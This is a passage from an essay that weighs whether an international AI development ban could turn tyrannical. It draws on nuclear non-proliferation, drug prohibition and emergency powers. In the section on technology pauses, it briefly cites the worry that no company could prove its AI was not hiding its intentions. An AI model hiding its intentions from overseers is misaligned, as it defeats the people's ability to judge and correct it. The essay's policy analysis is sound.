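Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors mostly see what a government declares. The Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, lets them visit undeclared places, usually at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. It also requires governments to report on everything from uranium mines to centrifuge factories. But states can decline to sign it. According to an IAEA summary that Energy Jobline (2025) republished, 31 states had full safeguards agreements but no protocol in force in 2024, and the agency could vouch only for the material they had declared.

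Export controls add a second barrier. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 48 members agree on what to withhold from buyers that do not accept safeguards. Since 1992 their lists have included goods that also have ordinary uses, such as precision machine tools. The group cannot punish anyone, so each government enforces the lists through its own laws.

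If the IAEA's 35-nation board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the board has considerable discretion over when to report. The Council then makes its own decision, which requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

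### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections while it secretly worked on a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors regularly visited. In 1991 a US-led coalition authorised by the Security Council drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. The Council then ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and to let inspectors go anywhere. Iraqi soldiers held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days over documents it had found, but within about two years the inspectors had destroyed the main nuclear facilities. Meanwhile a trade embargo impoverished the population. In December 1998 the inspectors left, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them.

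UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded within two weeks. Both governments claimed authority from earlier Council resolutions, but Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, later called the invasion illegal. American investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

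Nobody used force to stop North Korea from building a bomb. Inspectors found in 1992 that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, and the IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council the next year. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated a freeze instead, because a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. The freeze collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions and tightened them until 2017, with Russian and Chinese votes. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

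The IAEA's board first reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. When Iran refused to halt its most sensitive nuclear work, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, Iran then went far beyond the limits, and the sanctions returned in 2025.

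On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Neither country had authorisation from the IAEA or the Security Council. Both claimed self-defence, but the Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal. The IAEA (2025) recorded that its director general, Rafael Grossi, reminded the board of resolutions under which any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. By the end of June he had withdrawn all inspectors from Iran for their safety.

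The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, when President Trump announced "major combat operations" (Shalvey 2026, *IAEA visits to Iran have not been planned, Iranian official says*). The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November 2026. By early December, the war's tenth month, the US navy was blockading Iranian ports, Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz until the other side met seven conditions, and Trump had said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" (CBS News, *Live Updates*).

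In September 2026, after delaying three times, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new sanctions. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but have seen no other facility since the war began, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran's nuclear chief said in late November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

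The bombing has had mixed results in stopping Iran's nuclear programme. It destroyed or badly damaged the country's three enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran was trying to rebuild what the strikes had damaged. But the IAEA knew where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was before the bombing. It now believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site and can't account for the rest.

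### An unequal treaty

NPT members meet every few years to review how the treaty is working. The spring 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The last agreement dates from 2010, according to *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States had insisted on a sentence faulting Iran. Iran rejected it, and also objected that negotiators had deleted a condemnation of the attacks on its facilities. Negotiators had also deleted every expression of concern about North Korea's programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences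 should stop concentrating on regional disputes.

A failed conference leaves every country's legal duties unchanged, but it makes the bargain look worse to countries that gave up the bomb. Nine states held about 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Russia and the United States had 90% of them, and the last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026. Indian officials have long called this order "nuclear apartheid". It isn't totalitarian, since the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't tell people in member states how to vote or worship. But it is unequal, and it was used to justify the invasion of Iraq. Israel, one of the two countries now at war with Iran over its nuclear programme, has an undeclared arsenal and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

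An AI ban could turn out just as badly without approaching tyranny. The MIRI draft is fairer than the NPT in that the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. It is less fair in that most parties would have no vote on how the Executive Council runs the ban, while every NPT member has a say at review conferences.

### Why it never became a tyranny

The IAEA has no soldiers, and its members keep it short of money. Its statute also requires it to respect "the sovereign rights of States", so an inspector who is refused entry can only report it. These limits explain why the agency itself never ruled anyone. The Technical Body in the MIRI draft would have no troops either, so an AI ban could keep this protection.

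However, it does not explain why the states that do have soldiers never used non-proliferation to take control of much more. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors could go anywhere and had the backing of foreign armies, yet the powers that sent them never imposed the same arrangement on another country. One reason is that those powers are rivals. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral of Iran to the UN Security Council "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block further pressure (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)).

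The rival powers agreed to stop new countries from getting the bomb. Washington and Moscow wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War, and Russia and China voted for sanctions on both Iran and North Korea. But the powers competed over nearly everything else, so none could use the non-proliferation regime to rule the others' allies. Their rivalry kept the countries that attacked Iraq and Iran from acting in the whole world's name, though it did not prevent the attacks.

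An AI ban would depend on the same rivals, but its defenders hope for closer cooperation than this. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which American, Chinese, Russian, German, Japanese and British leaders all believe that their survival depends on nobody building superintelligence. Such an alliance would enforce a ban far better than the Security Council has handled Iran. It would also be harder to resist if its members ever used it for other purposes.

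Nuclear inspectors also have a narrow target, because hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry has a use for fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. Most people therefore never meet an inspector. The IAEA estimates that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need, or about 42 kilograms of uranium at 60% purity. The agency therefore counted Iran's 440.9 kilograms of it as enough for ten bombs. The amount needed depends on physics, so inspectors have not had to search for ever smaller quantities.

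Finally, governments have been able to tolerate some countries getting the bomb. When North Korea tested one, its enemies relied on deterrence and sanctions instead of invading. The United States punished India and Pakistan for their tests in 1998 but lifted most of the sanctions within a few years, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction. Enforcers who can accept an occasional failure do not need to search every building or attack whenever they suspect a violation.

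### Can inspectors watch chips as they watch uranium?

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount a violator needs | About 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium for a first bomb | Probably many thousands of chips with today's methods, but nobody knows |
| Change over time | Very little | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Ordinary users | Power companies, laboratories, a few navies | Businesses, universities, hospitals and, through the internet, most people |
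| Signs of secret work | Traces of uranium or plutonium in dust | Heat and electricity use, at large sites |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible for chips, easy for a trained model |

*The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that governments can track AI chips as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. It cites the near-monopolies of ASML and TSMC in manufacturing and Nvidia's dominance in design. Large data centres are also conspicuous. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much as a small town. A centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for a bomb each year might need only about a hundredth of that power and fit into an ordinary factory hall, and Iran kept two enrichment plants secret for years. Large AI projects therefore seem, if anything, easier to track than the ingredients of nuclear weapons.

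The nuclear comparison fails for small computing clusters. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, draw about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building. If better algorithms made clusters of this size dangerous, enforcement would no longer have a narrow target. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but the NPT offers little precedent for such a ban. Governments classify weapons designs, but the treaty does not forbid anyone to study nuclear physics.

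Critics doubt that inspection would work even for large projects. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, arms control is a good model for rules about AI but not for enforcing them, because nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. The article also argues that controls only move capability elsewhere, citing the Chinese company SMIC, which was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American export controls. But those controls were aimed at China, whereas a ban would include China as a founding member and put inspectors in SMIC's factories. The point about models is stronger, because an inspector can weigh uranium and determine what it can be used for, but nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is.

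The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* disputes the precedent. There were five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty took effect, and four more countries now have the bomb. The article credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies such as Japan and South Korea to go without nuclear weapons. This is probably largely true, and it also helps explain why no tyranny emerged, because governments that feel safe need less coercion to forgo such weapons. No outside power could protect a country from someone else's superintelligence in the same way, but a government that also feared superintelligence might want a ban for its own safety.

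The count of new nuclear powers slightly understates the treaty's success. Israel almost certainly had a bomb before 1970, and India and Pakistan never promised not to build one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, so nine in 2026 looks like a considerable success. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes much the same case and adds that an eighty-year delay might be enough for superintelligence as well. It also cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban by limited force. That precedent looks worse now that a much larger war has followed and inspectors have lost track of the uranium.

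### When one failure is too many

A regime can be a success by Kennedy's standard and still be nowhere near good enough for AI. Since 1970, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first bombs (South Africa later dismantled its own). That is four failures in 56 years, or one every 14 years. If a ban on superintelligence failed equally often, its chance of lasting thirty years without a failure would be

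e^(−30/14) ≈ 0.12

The true rate could be much lower, since few countries could build superintelligence and their leaders might be afraid to. It could also be higher, because private companies, which have never built nuclear weapons, can train AI models. Either way, if Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, governments could not rely on deterrence once someone had built it, as they did with North Korea's nuclear weapons.

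Enforcers who believed that advanced AI could kill everyone would wait for less evidence before attacking a suspected AI project than a suspected nuclear one. Suppose an attack would start a war that killed 100,000 people. If the suspected project would give one more country the bomb, and this would cause a million deaths on average, the attack would save lives on balance only if the chance that the suspicion was correct exceeded one in ten. If the project would kill all eight billion people, the threshold would be one in 80,000. Real governments don't decide by this arithmetic alone, and an attack on a nuclear power could kill far more than 100,000. But the more strongly they believed in the danger, the more innocent laboratories they would be prepared to bomb, and the more surveillance they would accept to find the guilty ones.

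Defenders of a ban can answer that it need not treat every violation as a catastrophe. The limits in the MIRI draft are so low that a model trained slightly above them would probably resemble the models people already use. Governments could respond with inspections and sanctions, and reserve force for projects much closer to superintelligence. That would restore some of the tolerance that has kept non-proliferation limited, though the draft's presumption that violators are trying to build superintelligence would make a milder response harder.

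Good inspections should also reduce attacks on innocent targets, but only if governments believe the inspectors. In March 2003, inspectors in Iraq correctly reported that they had found no nuclear programme, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway.

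## What did global drug prohibition do to civil liberties?

Drug prohibition is a better guide than nuclear non-proliferation to how an AI ban might treat individuals. Nuclear safeguards hardly affect anyone outside one industry, whereas drug police search cars, homes and pockets, and help to enforce treaties that almost every government has joined. Several national governments have imprisoned or killed people on a large scale in the name of drug prohibition, though it has not led to a world government.

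### From licences to prison sentences

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 was mainly a system of licences. It confined opium, coca, cannabis and the drugs made from them to medicine and science. It required governments to license growers, factories and traders, and to estimate each year how much their patients would need. Governments also had to punish unauthorised dealing, but the convention gave few details about how. A second convention, in 1971, extended controls to LSD, amphetamines, sedatives and other synthetic drugs.

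The third treaty, the UN convention against illicit traffic (1988), is largely about criminal law. Governments must make it a crime to produce, transport, sell or finance illegal drugs, or to launder the profits. They must also criminalize possession for personal use, but only as far as their constitutions and basic legal principles allow. Under the convention, prosecutors should use their discretion to make enforcement as effective as possible, and judges should consider how serious these crimes are before granting parole. Article 24 lets governments adopt stricter measures than the convention requires. The convention mentions human rights only once, in an article on destroying illegal crops.

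The International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of thirteen experts that meets in Vienna, monitors compliance with the drug conventions. It has no police and cannot fine anyone. Under the 1988 convention, it can ask a government for information, but it can call on that government to fix problems only with chemicals, equipment and trade documents. If the government ignores it, the Board can report this to the other governments. Under the 1961 convention, it can also recommend that other countries stop trading legal drugs with an offender. It seems never to have done so, and an embargo would mostly hurt patients who need morphine.

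Governments can add to the list of controlled drugs without negotiating a new treaty. In 2026 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, added three synthetic drugs, which other countries must now also control, according to the WHO (2026). The MIRI draft would give its Technical Body a similar power to decide which kinds of AI research to restrict.

### What governments did

A drug sale has no victim to report it, and buyer and seller both want to keep it secret, so police depend on informants, undercover agents and searches. The US Supreme Court used drug cases to widen police powers that apply to everyone. In 1988 it let officers search rubbish left out for collection without a warrant. The next year it let them look into a backyard greenhouse from a helicopter. In 1996 it let them stop drivers for minor traffic offences even if their real aim was to look for drugs.

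Police also gained more power to seize property. The 1988 convention requires governments to be able to confiscate drug profits, and invites them to consider making owners prove they got their property lawfully. American law had already gone further by letting police take money they suspected came from drugs without charging its owner. A 1984 law let them keep much of it, which gave them a financial reason to look for cash.

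The number of people in American prisons and jails for drug offences rose from about 41,000 in 1980 to more than 400,000 in 2019. Worldwide, about 10.1 million people came into contact with the criminal justice system over drugs in 2023, roughly two thirds of them for possession or personal use. These are figures from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which the Uruguayan weekly Brecha cites in *¿Reforma o nueva frustración?*

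Executions for drug offences are becoming more common. Harm Reduction International's *The Death Penalty for Drug Offences* reports at least 1,212 in 2025, 97% more than the year before and the most since the organisation began counting in 2007. Iran and Saudi Arabia accounted for most of the increase, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Harm Reduction International Report*. A later count by Amnesty International and Harm Reduction International put the total at 1,257, or 46% of all executions they recorded. The true number is probably higher, because China, North Korea and Vietnam keep their executions secret.

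In the Philippines, police killed drug suspects without trial. Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency in 2016 after promising to kill drug dealers. Police admitted killing more than 6,000 people in drug operations, and unidentified gunmen killed many others. In August 2017, officers shot Kian delos Santos, a 17-year-old schoolboy, and claimed that he had fired at them. Security cameras had recorded them dragging him away, and a court later convicted three of them of murder. The exact death toll is unknown. Brecha puts it at 30,000, which is at the high end of the usual estimates, and reports that Duterte will stand trial for crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court.

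### From arrests to air strikes

Until September 2025 the United States treated drug smugglers at sea as criminals. The Coast Guard boarded their boats, and the people on board had the right to a trial. On 2 September 2025 the American military instead destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed everyone on board. By 1 December 2026 it had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

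The US government justifies its strikes on alleged drug boats by saying that the country is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels. Rios and colleagues' *A timeline of US strikes on boats* reports that the administration calls the people killed "unlawful combatants" and claims, based on a classified legal finding, that it needs no court's approval for the killings. The administration had published no evidence that the boats carried drugs or belonged to cartels. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand, 2026) adds that the classified opinion covers a secret list of at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers. According to CBS News' *Death toll from U.S. boat strikes on alleged drug boats climbs*, relatives of Alejandro Carranza Medina, one of the dead, say he was out fishing. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the military followed its own targeting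 procedure, but not whether the strikes were legal.

The drug treaties don't authorise any of this. Under the 1988 convention, a country that suspects a foreign ship must ask the state where it is registered for permission to board, and must take account of the safety of life at sea. In *United States: UN experts demand end to unlawful killings at sea*, Saul, Tidball-Binz and other UN human rights experts (2026) called the strikes extrajudicial killings with no basis in the drug treaties or in counter-terrorism law. The experts, who have no power to make a government stop, also noted that the United States had indicated it could have intercepted the boats.

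American forces also seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face drug charges. The International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC, 2026), a network of groups that want milder drug laws, called the operation unlawful.

The president shifted enforcement from the Coast Guard to the air force by reclassifying a crime as an act of war, which required no treaty amendment. In practice, this deprived suspects of a trial. An AI ban would be more vulnerable to such reclassification than drug control was, because under the MIRI draft enforcers would already assume the worst about violators and could use force as a last resort.

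### How much of this did the treaties cause?

The treaties required governments to make the drug trade a crime but let them decide how harshly to punish it. About 190 countries have joined the 1988 convention. Harm Reduction International lists 36 countries that keep the death penalty for drug offences, and its joint count with Amnesty International found executions in only five: China, Iran, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Portugal belongs to all three treaties, but since 2001 it has sent people caught with small amounts of drugs to a panel that can refer them for treatment, instead of to a criminal court. Executions and mass imprisonment would be much more common among the treaties' members if the treaties were the main cause.

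The timing also suggests that national law often shaped the treaties. The United States passed its forfeiture rules and many of its long mandatory sentences before it signed the 1988 convention, which it had pressed other countries to negotiate. It could also put pressure on other countries in ways the Board could not. Since 1986 the president has had to judge each year whether the main drug-producing and transit countries are cooperating, and those that fail can lose American aid. Congress later made the goals of the 1988 convention part of the test. A poor country that adopted harsh drug laws may therefore have been responding more to American pressure than to the treaties, although the United States could present its demands as obligations that all parties to the treaties shared.

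The treaties are still partly to blame. They ruled out the mildest policy, a legal market, and so left a profitable trade to criminals, whose violence gave governments a reason to send in soldiers. UNODC has conceded much of this. *Making drug control ‘fit for purpose’* (2008), by its director Antonio Maria Costa, listed several unintended consequences of the way governments had run the system, including a huge criminal market, money diverted from health to policing, drug production that moved elsewhere when police suppressed it, and the exclusion of drug users from society. UNODC's *Organized Crime and its Threat to Security* (2009) repeated the point about crime but called the controls an "undeniable success", because far fewer people take illegal drugs than use tobacco or alcohol.

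That comparison is weak evidence of success, since alcohol and tobacco were far more popular than most other drugs before the first drug treaty. Costa's concession is also narrower than critics of prohibition sometimes suggest. He was mainly describing the black market and the neglect of health, and he wanted governments to keep prohibition and enforce it better.

The Board has sometimes tried to restrain governments. Since 2014 it has encouraged them to consider abolishing the death penalty for drug offences, and it condemned the killings in the Philippines soon after they began. But it could not stop Duterte from killing suspects, just as it could not have forced him to arrest them. An international body too weak to become a tyrant also cannot protect people from governments that act in the name of its treaties.

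### Countries that loosened their drug laws

The 1961 convention required Bolivia to abolish coca chewing, an old custom in the Andes. Bolivia's withdrawal from the convention took effect in January 2012, and it rejoined a year later with a reservation that allows the custom on its territory. A third of the members could have blocked its return, but only fifteen countries objected.

Bolivia has had less success in changing the rule for everyone. In *The World Health Organization coca review*, Jelsma (2026), who wants the controls lifted, compares the effect of chewing the leaf to that of coffee. According to Jelsma, a 1995 WHO study found no negative health effects from traditional use, but American threats to cut the WHO's funding prevented its publication. Bolivia asked for a new review in 2023. The WHO's outside experts again found no evidence of significant harm to public health, but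 in December 2025 the WHO recommended no change, partly because people can easily extract cocaine from the leaf.

Other governments have broken the rules. Colorado and Washington voted to legalise cannabis for recreational use in 2012, and many other American states followed. Uruguay legalised it in 2013 and Canada in 2018. Canada's foreign minister admitted that this would break the treaties. The Board protested, but nobody imposed effective sanctions on any of them. In December 2020 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs took cannabis off the list of the most dangerous drugs, as India Today NE's *United Nations removes marijuana from list of "world’s most dangerous drugs"* reported. The treaties still allow cannabis only for medicine and science.

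A broader review has begun. In March 2025 the commission adopted Colombia's proposal for a panel of 19 independent experts. UNODC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs establishes expert panel* announced the full membership a year later. The commission chose ten members, the UN secretary-general five, the Board three and the WHO one. Even governments that had opposed the panel or abstained spoke well of it at that meeting, according to IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026). The panel took written submissions until 15 November 2026 and should present its recommendations in 2027, two years before a general review of drug policy (CND, 2026). AllAfrica's *Khalid Tinasti rejoint le panel de l'ONU* reports that it may propose reforms but not challenge the structure of the three conventions.

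Drug prohibition has therefore been hard to repeal but fairly easy to defy, at least for countries that can withstand American pressure. The system never came close to removing governments' ability to set their own drug policy, which is reassuring about the risk of tyranny. But the same freedom would be a problem for an AI ban, because other governments could hardly tolerate superintelligence built in Canada as they have tolerated its legal cannabis sales.

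### How well does the comparison fit AI?

More than 300 million people use illegal drugs each year. Growers need only some land and seeds, and users keep buying drugs despite the bans. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so police enforcing an AI ban would have far fewer people to watch. Enforcing the ban would become much more like enforcing drug laws once copies of a dangerous model had leaked.

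| | Illegal drugs | Training a frontier model | Copying a leaked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could break the law | Hundreds of millions | Staff of a few companies and governments | Anyone with storage and an internet connection |
| Cost of starting | Often a few hundred dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Almost nothing, though running the model may need costly hardware |
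| What police would look for | Small packages, often in homes | Large data centres | Files on private computers |

Even today, everyone directly involved in a secret training run may want to hide it, as with a drug sale. Large data centres are hard to hide, but if the cost of training fell far enough, enforcers would have to rely on informants and searches, as drug police do. Demand for banned models would probably be weaker than demand for drugs as long as people could keep using existing models, but a company that secretly built a much better one could make a great deal of money.

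If the drug treaties are a guide, repression under an AI ban would come mainly from national governments, well before an international body was strong enough to oppress anyone. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia would write their own penalties for illegal training or research, and could tell critics that they were meeting a global obligation. Negotiators could reduce this danger by writing limits on enforcement into the treaty, such as a right to a public trial and a ban on the death penalty. But the governments that execute the most people would be the least likely to accept such limits, and a worldwide ban needs those governments as members.

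## Would a temporary AI pause stay temporary?

Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, and the last stage of their plan is to introduce it safely. By then, a ban authority would have inspectors, registers and a legal right to call in air strikes. Governments have a mixed record of giving up powers they acquired in a crisis.

### Why emergency powers outlast emergencies

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew like a ratchet during the world wars and the Depression. It took on new powers in each crisis and gave up only some of them afterwards, so the next expansion started from a higher level. Old laws and agencies survived, and people got used to them. In 1917, for example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for use against Germany, and in 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's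 banks. The journalist Becky Little recounts that forty years later, a Senate committee found that the national emergency he had declared was still in force, along with three others.

People who hold emergency powers benefit from keeping them. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) adds that leaders who want to rule by decree may exploit crises or invent them. But even an honest official will find it hard to declare a danger over. If she lifts restrictions too early and disaster follows, people will blame her, while few will notice what they lose if she keeps the restrictions a year too long. This bias toward keeping restrictions would be unusually strong with AI, because the disaster might kill everyone and there would be no clear sign that the danger had ended, such as an enemy's surrender in a war or a falling infection rate in a pandemic.

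But governments often give up emergency powers after a crisis. The American government lifted nearly all rationing and price controls within two years of the end of the Second World War. It kept the higher taxes and larger bureaucracy, which matter for Higgs's argument about the size of government but are far from tyranny.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, a country with a 4% risk of erosion in an ordinary year would have a 7% risk in a year of emergency.

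Emergencies may not cause the whole difference. Governments that already want to weaken their parliaments are more likely to declare emergencies, and countries in serious trouble may both declare emergencies and lose their democracy. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. That version covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59%, so the size of the estimate seems to depend on the method of analysis.

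An AI ban would normally rest on a statute or treaty, not a state of emergency. The finding would apply if a president enforced the ban by emergency decree, which is plausible. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI amended it, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

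### Renewal in the United States and Egypt

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to stop national emergencies from lingering. Under the Act, each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to vote every six months on whether it should continue. Congress has almost never held these votes, and presidents keep renewing the emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted 48 in force in August 2025. According to the Brennan Center's table, about thirty of the 65 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and May 2020 were still in force in June 2026. The oldest still in force dates from the Iran hostage crisis, which ended in January 1981.

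Presidents have also been declaring emergencies more often. They declared about seven per term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Donald Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term. In January 2026 he extended his energy emergency for another year without further explanation (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

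These numbers make the United States look less free than it is. Nearly all of the thirty or so older emergencies involve economic sanctions, mostly against foreign governments, militias and criminals, and most Americans never notice them. But a president can use an old power in a new way. In 2025 Trump used the law behind these sanctions to impose tariffs on most of the world, and the Supreme Court stopped him in February 2026.

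The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in both chambers. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes need the president's signature, so Congress now needs two thirds of each chamber to overcome a veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term.

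Egypt's emergency law did far more damage. It let the government detain people without charge, censor newspapers and send civilians to special courts. It was in force almost continuously from the 1967 war, and Hosni Mubarak, who became president in 1981, had it renewed for as long as he ruled. It expired in May 2012, the year after a revolution removed him.

Egypt's 2014 constitution then limited a state of emergency to three months and let parliament extend it once, by a two-thirds majority. After bombings at two churches in April 2017, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared an emergency, extended it once, let it lapse briefly and declared a new one. He repeated this until October 2021. Within days of the last emergency ending, parliament moved some of the same powers into ordinary law, such as military trials for people accused of attacking public facilities.

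### How COVID-19 powers ended

The pandemic is a better test of the ratchet, because almost every government took extraordinary powers at about the same time. Most later gave up the harshest of these powers. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired in March 2022. The American national emergency ended in April 2023, when Biden signed a resolution passed by Congress. China abandoned mass lockdowns in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities.

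Governments kept some pandemic powers or used them for other purposes. British ministers imposed lockdowns mainly under a public health law from 1984, which remains in force. In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, officials turned people's health codes red in June 2022 to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. When Hungary's pandemic emergency ended in 2022, Viktor Orbán's government declared another over the war in Ukraine, and parliament was still extending that emergency in 2025.

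Lockdowns ended fairly quickly because they hurt nearly everyone, and because people could see infections and deaths fall. Sanctions last longer because they mostly hurt foreigners, and lifting them can look like a concession. How long a measure lasts also depends on the rules for ending it. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted within hours to end it, and the constitution obliged him to comply.

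An AI ban would share features with both lockdowns and sanctions. Most people would hardly notice it, because they would lose only products that nobody had built yet. But AI companies and their investors would lose a great deal and would lobby hard to end it, a pressure that few emergency powers have faced.

### Technology pauses that ended and some that didn't

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) divides past technology moratoria into those that soon ended and those that became lasting bans. The first group includes the pauses on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and on gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous in order to study them. The second includes bans on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and heritable gene editing. He also cites Germany's moratorium on nuclear power as a temporary measure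 that became permanent.

| Moratorium | Began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Scientists resumed most of them under safety rules in 1975 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017 but ordered a new pause in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests | 1958 | It collapsed in 1961, but a 1963 treaty banned all tests except underground ones |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 onwards | Many countries passed bans, which are still in force |
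| German nuclear power | 2011 | A three-month moratorium led to a phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023 |

The scientists who called for the recombinant DNA pause wanted to resume their own work. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions, with stricter ones for riskier experiments. Further research suggested that the dangers were smaller than the scientists had feared, and the American government began relaxing its rules within a few years. By 1982 doctors could prescribe insulin made with recombinant DNA.

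Human cloning had no such constituency. Few people want to clone a child, and many object to the act itself, so evidence that it was safe would not settle whether to allow it. The test ban lasted for a different reason. Its main signatories gave up little, because they could still test bombs underground.

Many people want to build advanced AI and expect great benefits from it, as was true of recombinant DNA. But nobody has a test for dangerous AI as good as the biologists' tests for dangerous bacteria. Barnett thinks governments would therefore extend a temporary pause by default, because no company could prove that its AI was not hiding its intentions. If chips kept piling up during the pause, resuming would also be more frightening, because developers could use them all at once and AI might improve very suddenly. Barnett put the chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten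 years, with no fixed end date, at 10% to 50%.

His cases give weak support for such an estimate, because he picked a handful to illustrate a point. Two of the lasting bans also fit his account badly. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests broke down, and governments negotiated the later ban separately. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so its 2011 moratorium returned it to a policy that the government had only just weakened.

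Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that other participants in the same debate disagreed about how a pause would end. The AI researcher Nora Belrose expected the decision about when to lift it to become a culture-war issue with little connection to safety research. David Manheim, who supports a moratorium, doubted that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed that it was irrelevant. He is probably right about that case, but people may never agree that the danger has passed.

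### Is a lasting ban a tyranny?

Some lasting bans restrict a few specialists and leave everyone else about as free as before. Britain has banned reproductive cloning since 2001 without constant surveillance of homes or laboratories. China used its ordinary criminal courts to imprison the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, similarly says that California has come close to banning new housing without the police state that people a century ago would have thought necessary.

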